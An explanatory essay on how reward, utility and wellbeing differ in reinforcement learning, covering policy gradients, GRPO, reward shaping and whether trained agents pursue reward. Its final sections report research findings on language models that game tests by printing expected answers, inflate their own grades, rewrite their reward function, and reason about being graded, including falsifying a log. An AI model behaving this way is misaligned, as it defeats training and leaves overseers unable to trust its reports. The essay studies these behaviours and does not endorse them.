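# Reward, utility and wellbeing in reinforcement learning: three different quantities

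## Three quantities that are easily taken for one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numbers called rewards as feedback. Decision theory uses numbers called utilities to describe what a person or a machine would choose. One subject of ethics is wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. More of each quantity is better in some sense, and it is easy to establish something about one and then assume it is true of another.

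Ana, an invented user, opens a video app at midnight and keeps watching the episodes it offers until half past one, despite having work in the morning. The app's training procedure records the 90 minutes watched as the reward. Ana could have closed the app at any moment, so her choices imply that she preferred another episode to sleep, and her utility function must assign the episode a higher number than sleep. The lost sleep reduces her wellbeing, leaving her tired and short-tempered the next day.

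Small changes to the story can alter one of these quantities without altering the others. If Ana dozes off on the sofa while the app keeps playing, the procedure records the same minutes, though she has chosen nothing. If she watches the same episodes on DVD, she gets what she prefers, but the app records zero. If she has the next day off and can sleep until ten, her choice and the 90 minutes stay the same, but the late night does her very little harm. The reward is stored in the software's records and used to change the software, and Ana never receives it.

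### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the software that picks actions) interacts with an environment (whatever the actions affect). At each step the agent faces a situation, which textbooks call a "state", and takes an action. It then receives a reward and faces a new situation. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training uses the rewards to change it. In Ana's case, the situation is the hour and what she has watched so far, the action is the video the agent offers her, and the reward is the number of minutes she watches.

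A single reward matters less than what the rewards come to over time. That total is the return, for which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Let one step be one night and let γ be 0.9. If the app serves Ana cliffhangers, she might watch 90 minutes tonight, 20 tomorrow because she is exhausted, and none the night after, for a return of 90 + 18 + 0 = 108. If it serves her something with a proper ending, she might watch 50, 60 and 60 minutes, for a return of 50 + 54 + 48.6 = 152.6. The second policy yields less reward tonight but a higher return. Ana also sleeps more under it, but her sleep affects the return only through the minutes she watches later.

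Nobody knows in advance how Ana will respond, so algorithms work with averages. The value function gives the expected return from a given situation under a given policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in situation s and follows that policy. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), puts the contrast in terms of time: reward measures performance now, the value function performance in the long run.

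In chess the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and in Ana's app a timer supplies it, but answers to questions have no such simple measure of quality. Developers of language models therefore often train from human comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the scores serve as rewards in the loop above. Developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, although Lambert points out that the preferred answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers. The method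 is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable solutions. The rewards it produces are based on the preferences of the raters, who may not be the people who will use the model.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparison between two things, such as Ana's preference for the episode over sleep. A preference ordering extends such comparisons to a whole set of options, or of gambles over options. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Ana's episode and sleep could get 1 and 0, or 700 and 3. When the ordering also covers gambles and satisfies certain axioms, the spacing between the numbers also carries information, and fewer sets of numbers fit the ordering.

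Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or benefit, and economists long explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them. Since the work of Vilfredo Pareto in the 1900s, and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, most economists have started from people's preferences and used utility only as a number that represents them.

In this representational sense, saying that Ana maximises her utility means only that she chooses what she prefers, and "prefers" has several readings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a disposition to choose one option over another, a subjective liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. At midnight Ana is disposed to choose the episode, but if asked over lunch, she may well judge that she should have gone to bed. These two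 readings order her options differently, so they give two utility functions, and her viewing history is evidence only for the one based on her disposition to choose.

### What is good for Ana

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes wellbeing as what is ultimately good *for* someone. A Vermeer painting has aesthetic value, but its serenity is not good for the painting itself. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups.

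Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so Ana's enjoyment of the episodes has to be weighed against a miserable Tuesday. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any pleasant illusion she liked for the rest of her life. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to enter it.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. If only present desires count, one more episode at half past twelve is more or less by definition good for Ana. If desires about her life as a whole count for more, it probably isn't. Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows why theorists have moved away from simply counting satisfied desires. The drug is free and gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong craving every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies one more desire each day without any apparent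 benefit.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. If health is on the list, sleep matters to Ana's wellbeing however she feels about it. Critics find it elitist to call something good for people who neither want nor enjoy it.

Of these, the desire theory makes utility and wellbeing easiest to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to see wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. On the simplest version of that view, Ana's choice would settle whether the late night was good for her.

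### The quantities side by side

One way to distinguish the quantities is to ask what would show that a given number is wrong. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends testing rewards by finding two courses of events that everyone concerned would rank the same way and checking whether the returns agree with that ranking. If a self-driving car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a drive that covers four stretches and then crashes totals +3, which is higher than the 0 for a car that stays parked. Knox and his co-authors could apply the test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven had this fault.

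A reward function can pass that test and still rank gambles incorrectly. Knox gives arrival a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. A drive with a 90% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but the person whose preferences the returns are supposed to match would much rather stay parked.

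Reward and utility also differ in which changes to their numbers matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change which policies are best. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all possible courses of events from a given situation have the same length. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 until the exit, the best policy is to take the quickest way out. If 2 is added to every reward, each step gives +1, and the best policy is to wander forever. Adding 2 to every option's utility, by contrast, does not change how the options rank.

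| | Whose it is | What produces the number | Harmless changes | Evidence that the number is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | The training procedure's; designers choose it | A formula, a recorded measurement, a program that checks answers, or a reward model | Multiplying by a positive constant; adding a constant only where all courses of events have equal length | A worse outcome, by the designers' own ranking, gets the higher return |
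| **Utility** | The agent whose preferences it represents | The agent's choices or stated rankings | Any change that keeps the order, if only sure options matter; with gambles, only positive affine transformations (multiply by a positive constant, add a constant) | The agent prefers the option with the lower number |
| **Wellbeing** | The one whose life it is | Facts about pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods, depending on the theory | A new unit, if it applies to everyone alike; a new zero can alter which lives count as worth living | The person is no better off although the number rose, or the theory behind it leaves out something good or bad for her |

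The entries for wellbeing are the least certain. Designers can correct a reward function by checking it against their own ranking of outcomes, and an economist can correct a utility function by observing more of the agent's choices. Correcting a wellbeing score requires a view about what makes a life go well, and hedonists and their critics still disagree about that.

### How the literature runs them together

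Researchers do not agree on what a reward function represents, a problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as "slippage". Some writers take reward to be the intrinsic desirability of a state or an action. Others take it to be a biological signal that promotes learning or evolutionary success. In reward shaping, where designers add extra rewards as hints, it marks what is useful as a means to something else, and elsewhere it marks the goal itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the flexibility of the mathematics, which is compatible with all of these readings. They object that preferences, goals, intentions and values all end up under one label, and that researchers then treat the problem of giving AI systems the right values as one of learning the right reward function. Researchers could instead use other formal tools, such as a logical specification for a goal or a partial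 plan for an intention.

Textbook language contributes to the confusion. Murphy calls maximising expected summed reward an instance of the "maximum expected utility principle". This is mathematically sound, because expected return ranks policies the way expected utility ranks gambles. But the ranking follows from a formula that a designer wrote, and it need not match any person's preferences. Pairing reward with utility is also not quite right formally. In Knox's comparison of terms across neighbouring fields, utility corresponds to return, and reward has no counterpart in utility theory.

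The habit goes back at least to 1999, when Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, wrote of reward signals that "partially reflect" an agent's "private utility function", and of a "world utility" that measures the performance of a whole system, such as a communication network. In their usage, a designer sets both kinds of utility, so the word no longer refers to preferences that somebody already has. "Value" is similarly ambiguous. Lambert observes that papers on training from human feedback use it both for a numerical estimate of future reward and for a moral principle, and don't always make clear which is meant.

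The word "utility" was already ambiguous in economics. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use it both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, and that moral philosophers have picked up the habit. He would stop using "utility" for a person's good, because "good" and "wellbeing" already mean that.

Research on recommender systems, such as Ana's app, can combine these confusions. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers in the field model the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that these are the items they find most rewarding. Concluding that Ana's 90 minutes benefited her takes two inferences. The first is from the minutes to her preferences, and it fails if she was asleep on the sofa. The second is from her preferences to her good. Broome suggests that economists tend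 to accept this second inference, either because they think a person's good consists in getting what she prefers or because they assume that people work out their preferences by asking what is better for them. The latter reason is a factual claim about how people decide, and Ana wasn't deciding that way at half past twelve.

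## How a reward number changes a policy

Developers train many language models, and many other systems, with policy-gradient methods. These methods sample actions from the policy and then adjust its probabilities according to the results. In a single update the policy first samples an action, and the training procedure assigns that action a reward. The procedure then subtracts a baseline, which is usually an estimate of the typical reward in that situation. What remains is the advantage. If it is positive, the procedure makes the action more likely in that situation, and if it is negative, less likely. In symbols:

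θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy network, α for the step size, R for the reward and b for the baseline. The last factor is the direction in which to move θ so that action a becomes more probable in situation s. The reward enters the formula only as part of a multiplier on that direction. (Whether a network trained this way comes to aim at reward is a separate question.)

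### One update by hand

Suppose Ana's app chooses between a comedy and a thriller, each with probability 0.50. A video that she finishes earns a reward of 1 and a video that she abandons earns 0. Tonight she would finish the thriller and abandon the comedy. In the simplest possible policy each video has one adjustable number, called a logit, and the probability of the thriller is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

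where d is the thriller's logit minus the comedy's. Both logits start at 0. Let the baseline be 0.5 and the step size 1.

The app samples the thriller, so the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For this kind of policy, the gradient for the sampled video's logit is 1 minus that video's probability, and the gradient for the other logit is minus the other video's probability. Here the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. The thriller's logit therefore rises by 0.25 and the comedy's falls by 0.25, which makes d equal to 0.5 and raises the thriller's probability from 0.50 to about 0.62.

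If the app had offered the comedy instead, the reward would have been 0 and the advantage −0.5. The comedy's logit would have fallen by 0.25 and the thriller's would have risen by 0.25, so the thriller's probability would again have been 0.62. In this example, a reward of 0 for the comedy has the same effect on the policy as a reward of 1 for the thriller.

If the rewards are 101 and 100, with a baseline of 100.5, the advantages are still 0.5 and −0.5, and the update is identical. It would also be identical for rewards of −1 and −2 with a baseline of −1.5, where both outcomes look like punishments.

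| Rewards (thriller, comedy) | Baseline | Thriller's probability if the app offered the thriller | Thriller's probability if the app offered the comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 101, 100 | 100.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0 | none | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 101, 100 | none | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The bottom row shows why baselines are useful. Averaged over the two videos the app might have offered, d grows by 0.5 in all four set-ups. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every action's reward cancels out on average. But training updates the policy from individual samples. With rewards around 100 and no baseline, whichever video the app offers first becomes nearly certain to be offered again, and if it was the worse one, the policy may take a very long time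 to recover.

In tasks with many steps, the return replaces the single reward, and the usual baseline is the value function. Ana's cliffhangers brought a return of 108 discounted minutes, and the episodes with proper endings brought 152.6. If the app offers both equally often, the value of the situation is the average, 130.3, and the advantages are −22.3 and +22.3. The app becomes less likely to serve cliffhangers, even though their return is high, because it is below the baseline.

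### Grading on a curve

Training a second network to estimate the baseline is expensive when the policy is a large language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets a baseline from the policy's other answers to the same question. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program that checks answers, or a preference model, gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is then

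Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ is the group's mean reward, σ its standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The answer with a reward of 0.9 has an advantage of about +1.4, so the update makes it more likely. If the rewards are instead 1.0, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.035. The answer with a reward of 0.9 now has an advantage of about −1.4, so the update makes it less likely.

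The two advantages are equal in size, although one answer's reward was 0.4 above its group's mean and the other's was only 0.05 below. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards as well as their level. When all answers in a group get the same reward, as when all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. As *LamPO* (2026) points out, the update for an answer depends only on how far its reward is from the group mean.

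A reward of 0.9 or a negative reward therefore doesn't by itself show whether an answer was good. Even a positive advantage means only that the answer scored above its comparison group, so the best of four wrong proofs can have one. The procedure also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so a correct line in a weak answer becomes less likely along with the mistakes around it.

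Current systems add two brakes. *ReMaRL* (2026), which applies GRPO to language models that write by filling in masked words, gives the usual form. For each action the procedure computes ρ, the new probability divided by the old one, and replaces the plain product ρA with

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A},

where clip holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is now the width of the permitted change. If ε is 0.2, an action that started at 0.50 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.60. The second brake is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. With that penalty in place, the policy that training favours is a compromise between high reward and closeness to the reference.

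### Changes that leave the best policy alone

So far the comparison has been between single updates. A designer also needs to know which changes to the rewards leave the final target of training where it was, and for that the useful fact is that expected return is a weighted sum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) Fπ(s, a),

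where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and Fπ(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. They call two reward functions equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies every J by the same constant, but it may change how training goes. Without normalisation, multiplying the rewards and the baseline by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 10, and the thriller's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.99 in one update.

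Adding a constant c to every reward changes J by c times the (discounted) number of steps, which explains Knox's condition that all episodes have the same length.

A much larger family of harmless changes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Reward shaping helps where the real reward comes rarely, but the agent may collect the added hints instead of finishing the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met the problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again and again. Ng and his co-authors avoid this with a potential Φ, a number that the designer attaches to each situation. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the designer adds

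F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Summing the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, cancels nearly all the terms, because the potential added on entering a situation is subtracted on leaving it. The sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started, where it ended and how long it took. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. *PhysEDA* (2026) uses shaping for circuit design and starts every run from an empty layout, so Φ(s₀) is the same in every run and subtracting the baseline removes it.

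The maze with a reward of −1 per step shows the cancellation. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is minus the number of steps to the exit. The shaped reward is then −1 + 1 = 0 for a step towards the exit and −1 − 1 = −2 for a step away. From three steps away, the direct walk has an original return of −3 and a shaped return of 0. A walk that begins with one step in the wrong direction has an original return of −5 and a shaped return of −2, so shaping adds 3 to the return of both walks. If the designer had instead added a bonus of 3 for each step closer and no penalty for each step back, pacing back and forth would give rewards of +2 and −1 in turn. The agent would gain 1 per round trip and have no reason to leave.

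The potential in this maze matches the optimal value function, which is the expected return under the best policy. Devidze (2024) notes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that shaping can be most informative with this potential. Each shaped reward then equals the move's advantage over the best move, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step without having to wait until it reaches the exit. A perfectly trained agent therefore receives a reward of 0 at every step in the shaped maze, while the same behaviour earns −1 at every step in the original.

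Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any change to the rewards other than positive scaling or adding potential-based terms may make a worse policy optimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment, such as that all episodes have equal length.

The classical guarantee for shaping has two conditions that are easy to miss in practice. The first concerns how episodes end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) discusses episodes that end in situations with different potentials. If the north exit has a potential of 5 and the south exit 0, shaping favours the north exit even though nothing in the original task does. The paper accepts this bias during learning because it keeps the agent exploring in a useful direction, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy. The second condition is that the potential stays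 fixed throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that current systems often revise their shaping rewards as value estimates improve and novelty wears off, and considers it an open question how the speed of these revisions affects the stability of learning.

### When the agent can end the episode

Adding 2 to every reward changed the agent's policy from taking the quickest way out of a maze to wandering endlessly. The constant is added at every step, so when the agent controls the length of the episode, a positive constant rewards staying longer and a negative one penalizes it.

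*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, illustrates this with a task that has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. In one version, every reward is +1 and the best policy is to keep going until the time limit. The other version subtracts 2 from every reward, making each one −1, so the best policy is to end the episode at once.

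The effect also appears when nobody chose the constant. In adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's, and its output is converted into the agent's reward. Depending on the conversion formula, the rewards may all be positive or all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared these with rewards that could take either sign. With positive rewards, the agent failed to learn the task in every environment tested, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes and less frequent success, because failing quickly also stopped the negative rewards. Rewards that could take either sign led to slightly longer episodes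 in which the agents completed the task.

Rewards learned from human comparisons have a similar weakness. If people compare stretches of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant to every learned reward changes none of the predicted comparisons, so the data cannot show where zero lies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) warns that when tasks vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to treat the end of an episode as a situation that continues forever with a reward of 0, which sets a zero point for the other rewards. Many researchers instead make every episode the same length.

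Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. In a task that can end, the potential must return to zero at the end, so the last step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the last step adds 20, which is the discounted total the agent would have received from the constant by continuing forever. The added rewards then give the agent no reason to delay ending the task.

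Adding a constant to a language model's reward can distort what the model learns, depending on where the constant is added. The reward usually arrives once, for the complete answer, and adding 5 to every answer's reward doesn't change which answers training favours. Adding a small reward for every token would favour longer answers, regardless of their content.

### The reward that trains best

Potential-based shaping protects an optimum that the designer already has in mind. But a real agent has limited memory, foresight and experience, and may never get near that optimum. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore asked which reward function leads a given agent to do best by a separate standard. They call the standard fitness, F, and define the optimal reward as

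r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns with reward function r in an environment drawn from some range of environments. The agent learns from r and never from F.

In their main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding the agent only for being fed, the direct translation of fitness into reward, did very poorly. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only one also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was much larger, the agent drank enough but ate too rarely.

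The winning reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. The most successful agent in the experiment was hungry nearly all the time, so it received negative rewards for almost its whole life.

In a second experiment the food was inside boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a less negative reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. The agent practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps without any gain in fitness, and already knew how to open them when food appeared.

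Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put the point in terms of designers. The designer has an objective reward, here 1 for each worm that a simulated bird eats, and may give the bird a different internal reward. The bird searches three dead-end corridors and cannot see a worm until it stands on it. Nor does it keep track of which corridors it has already checked. The researchers looked for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for actions that the bird had not tried recently in its current position. They measured worms per step, which come to the following totals over 200,000 steps:

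| Bird | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Trained on the designer's own objective | about 2 |
| Moving at random | about 1,200 |
| Trained on the best internal reward | about 14,900 |
| With a memory of the places it has checked | about 23,100 |

The best internal reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Someone who inferred the designer's wishes from these weights would wrongly conclude that the designer cared mostly about variety and only slightly about eating worms. The designer may also know things that the agent does not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes this possibility in its formal account by letting the designer observe more than the agent does.

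The gap between the two rewards comes from the agent's limits. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead, and the internal reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid, the designer's own objective worked as well as any alternative. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. The evidence comes from small simulated worlds, where researchers can run thousands of whole lifetimes and count worms exactly. A developer without such a count would have no standard for choosing the better reward.

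## Whether a trained system aims at reward

After enough updates, Ana's app serves the episodes that keep her viewing minutes high. When training works, it selects policies that get reward, but this doesn't mean that the resulting policy has reward as its goal. A policy with that goal would fake the timer's reading if it could. The app's policy might instead be a set of habits, such as offering thrillers on weeknights. As long as nobody can tamper with the timer, both kinds of policy produce the same viewing minutes.

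Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, argues that the goal a trained system pursues need not be the reward. He loosely calls this goal "utility", and doesn't mean numbers that represent a preference ordering. He also separates "optimised" from "optimising". A bottle cap is optimised for its purpose but isn't optimising anything. Evolution selected people for replication, and people want things that go along with it, such as a family, but very few try to donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they can.

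He imagines an agent trained on mazes where the exit door is always red. In new mazes, the doors are blue and red objects are scattered around. The agent might still find the exit, or it might twitch and walk into walls. It might instead skilfully find a red object in every maze, which would suggest it had been pursuing red things all along.

Mikulik adds that a policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which the training procedure uses only afterwards. He concludes that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But people do pursue such things. For example, they work to be remembered well after they die, which they will never observe. A policy could likewise pursue reward through a belief or prediction about it, and whether training produces such a policy is an empirical question.

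Langosco and colleagues ran a real version of the maze in 2022. They rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skill in new situations but doesn't pursue the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment among the famous examples of right behaviour for wrong reasons. The experiment shows that selection by reward can produce a competent policy that ignores the rewarded object. It is weak evidence about systems that know how their training works, because this agent had no concept of a reward and had never seen the coin anywhere else during training.

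### Turner's argument

Mikulik leaves open what a trained system pursues. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward probably won't be the main goal of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not build a model of the environment to plan with.

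Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and gripping it. None of these computations concerned the button. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and then put away less rubbish, so pressing it is a bad plan by the aims the robot already has. Turner thinks people mostly avoid seizing their own reward for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can foresee that doing so would make him stop caring about them.

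Training selects for high reward, but this doesn't prove that it will eventually find reward optimizers. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only at the exit and the exit is the only red object, policies that aim at reward, at exits or at red things all score the same. Evolution, too, selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care about it. But equal scores also give no reason to expect training to favor the other policies over the one that aims at reward.

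Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that such proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to get cocaine. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, does aim at reward, but he considers it irrelevant to practice.

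### What the critics reply

Critics doubt that a model-free training method guarantees a policy that doesn't pursue reward. In one example, only the left of two slot machines pays. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and if the machines are swapped after its weights are frozen, it keeps choosing left. A second network is trained by the same method, but it has a memory, sees its past rewards, and experiences frequent swaps during training. With its weights frozen, it still follows the reward after a swap, trying the old machine a few times, getting nothing, and moving to the other one. Its inputs include the rewards, which gives it what Mikulik said a policy lacks.

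A planning system predicts the reward of many possible futures and picks the best, so it pursues reward by design, as far as its predictions are correct. A chess program of this kind, however, searches for won positions. Its model covers the board but not the computer that stores the reward of 1 for a win, so its search cannot include plans to change that number.

Another reply is that training on varied tasks may favour an aim at reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, assess each possible motivation by how far acting on it would cause training to keep it. Wanting to put away rubbish helps only on tasks that involve rubbish, whereas wanting reward helps on every task. Turner had acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking in this way. Yet the same reasoning also favours quite different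 motivations. A capable system that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would also perform well in training, to keep its influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take similar aims seriously, such as wanting to be deployed.

Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish two meanings of "reward": the number stored in a log file and the number that training uses. A system that raised only the logged number would get no reinforcement for it, so training does not select for that aim.

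Part of the dispute is about what "optimization target" means. The training algorithm's target is expected return, and the textbooks are right that reinforcement learning maximises reward in this sense, or at least is designed to. But the resulting policy isn't necessarily the best possible one, and even the best possible policy might achieve its high return without internally aiming at reward.

### Is reward hacking a different phenomenon?

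Language models trained on programming tasks sometimes write code that just prints the answers the tests expect. Many people took this "reward hacking" as evidence against Turner. He has since replied that the term covers two phenomena. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. He argues that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. A model that prints the expected answers may be aiming only to pass the tests, which correlates with reward, like reaching the red door.

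The distinction is valid but limited. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general drive towards reward. But Turner's 2022 definition required only that a system reliably choose reward over completing the task, not that it tamper with the reward. A model that prints expected answers meets that definition, unless its "task" is redescribed as passing the tests. His later prediction also requires the system to try to influence the reward signal itself.

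Turner has also withdrawn a 2022 argument, which assumed that an agent would acquire other aims before it learned what reward was. But language models are trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and misbehaving AI before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have thoughts about reward that its updates can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

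### Tests on language models

The simplest test is to let a model set its own reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the reward signal instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.) In the first condition, the reward came from an external measure. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

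When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries under the third condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model's average grade for its own summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got 75% of the answers right.

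Africa and Ting also prove that the best policy takes an action that always yields the maximum reward of 1 if one is available and honest work yields at most some lower amount r. Choosing honest work for one step gives up at least 1 − r in reward. The proof and the experiment both concern what training selects. A top grade brings an above-average reward whatever the answer, so the update makes top grades more likely, and this happens even in a model that does not know what its grades are for.

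Reward tampering is closer to what Turner had in mind. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Some did, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the rate was below 1%, that neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour, and that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but it would also fit a model that aims at reward and rarely detects the opportunity to tamper with it.

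OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined what o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote while reasoning during a part of its training that came before any safety training. On tests of alignment, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased on ordinary engineering tasks, and longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one transcript the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Such reasoning is rare in normal use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, but these figures come from different models.

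These words do not establish the model's motive. A model may use "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeat what it has read about AI, or want reward as a means to something else. It can also stop writing about reward and keep the same motive. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now acted well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its old reasons.

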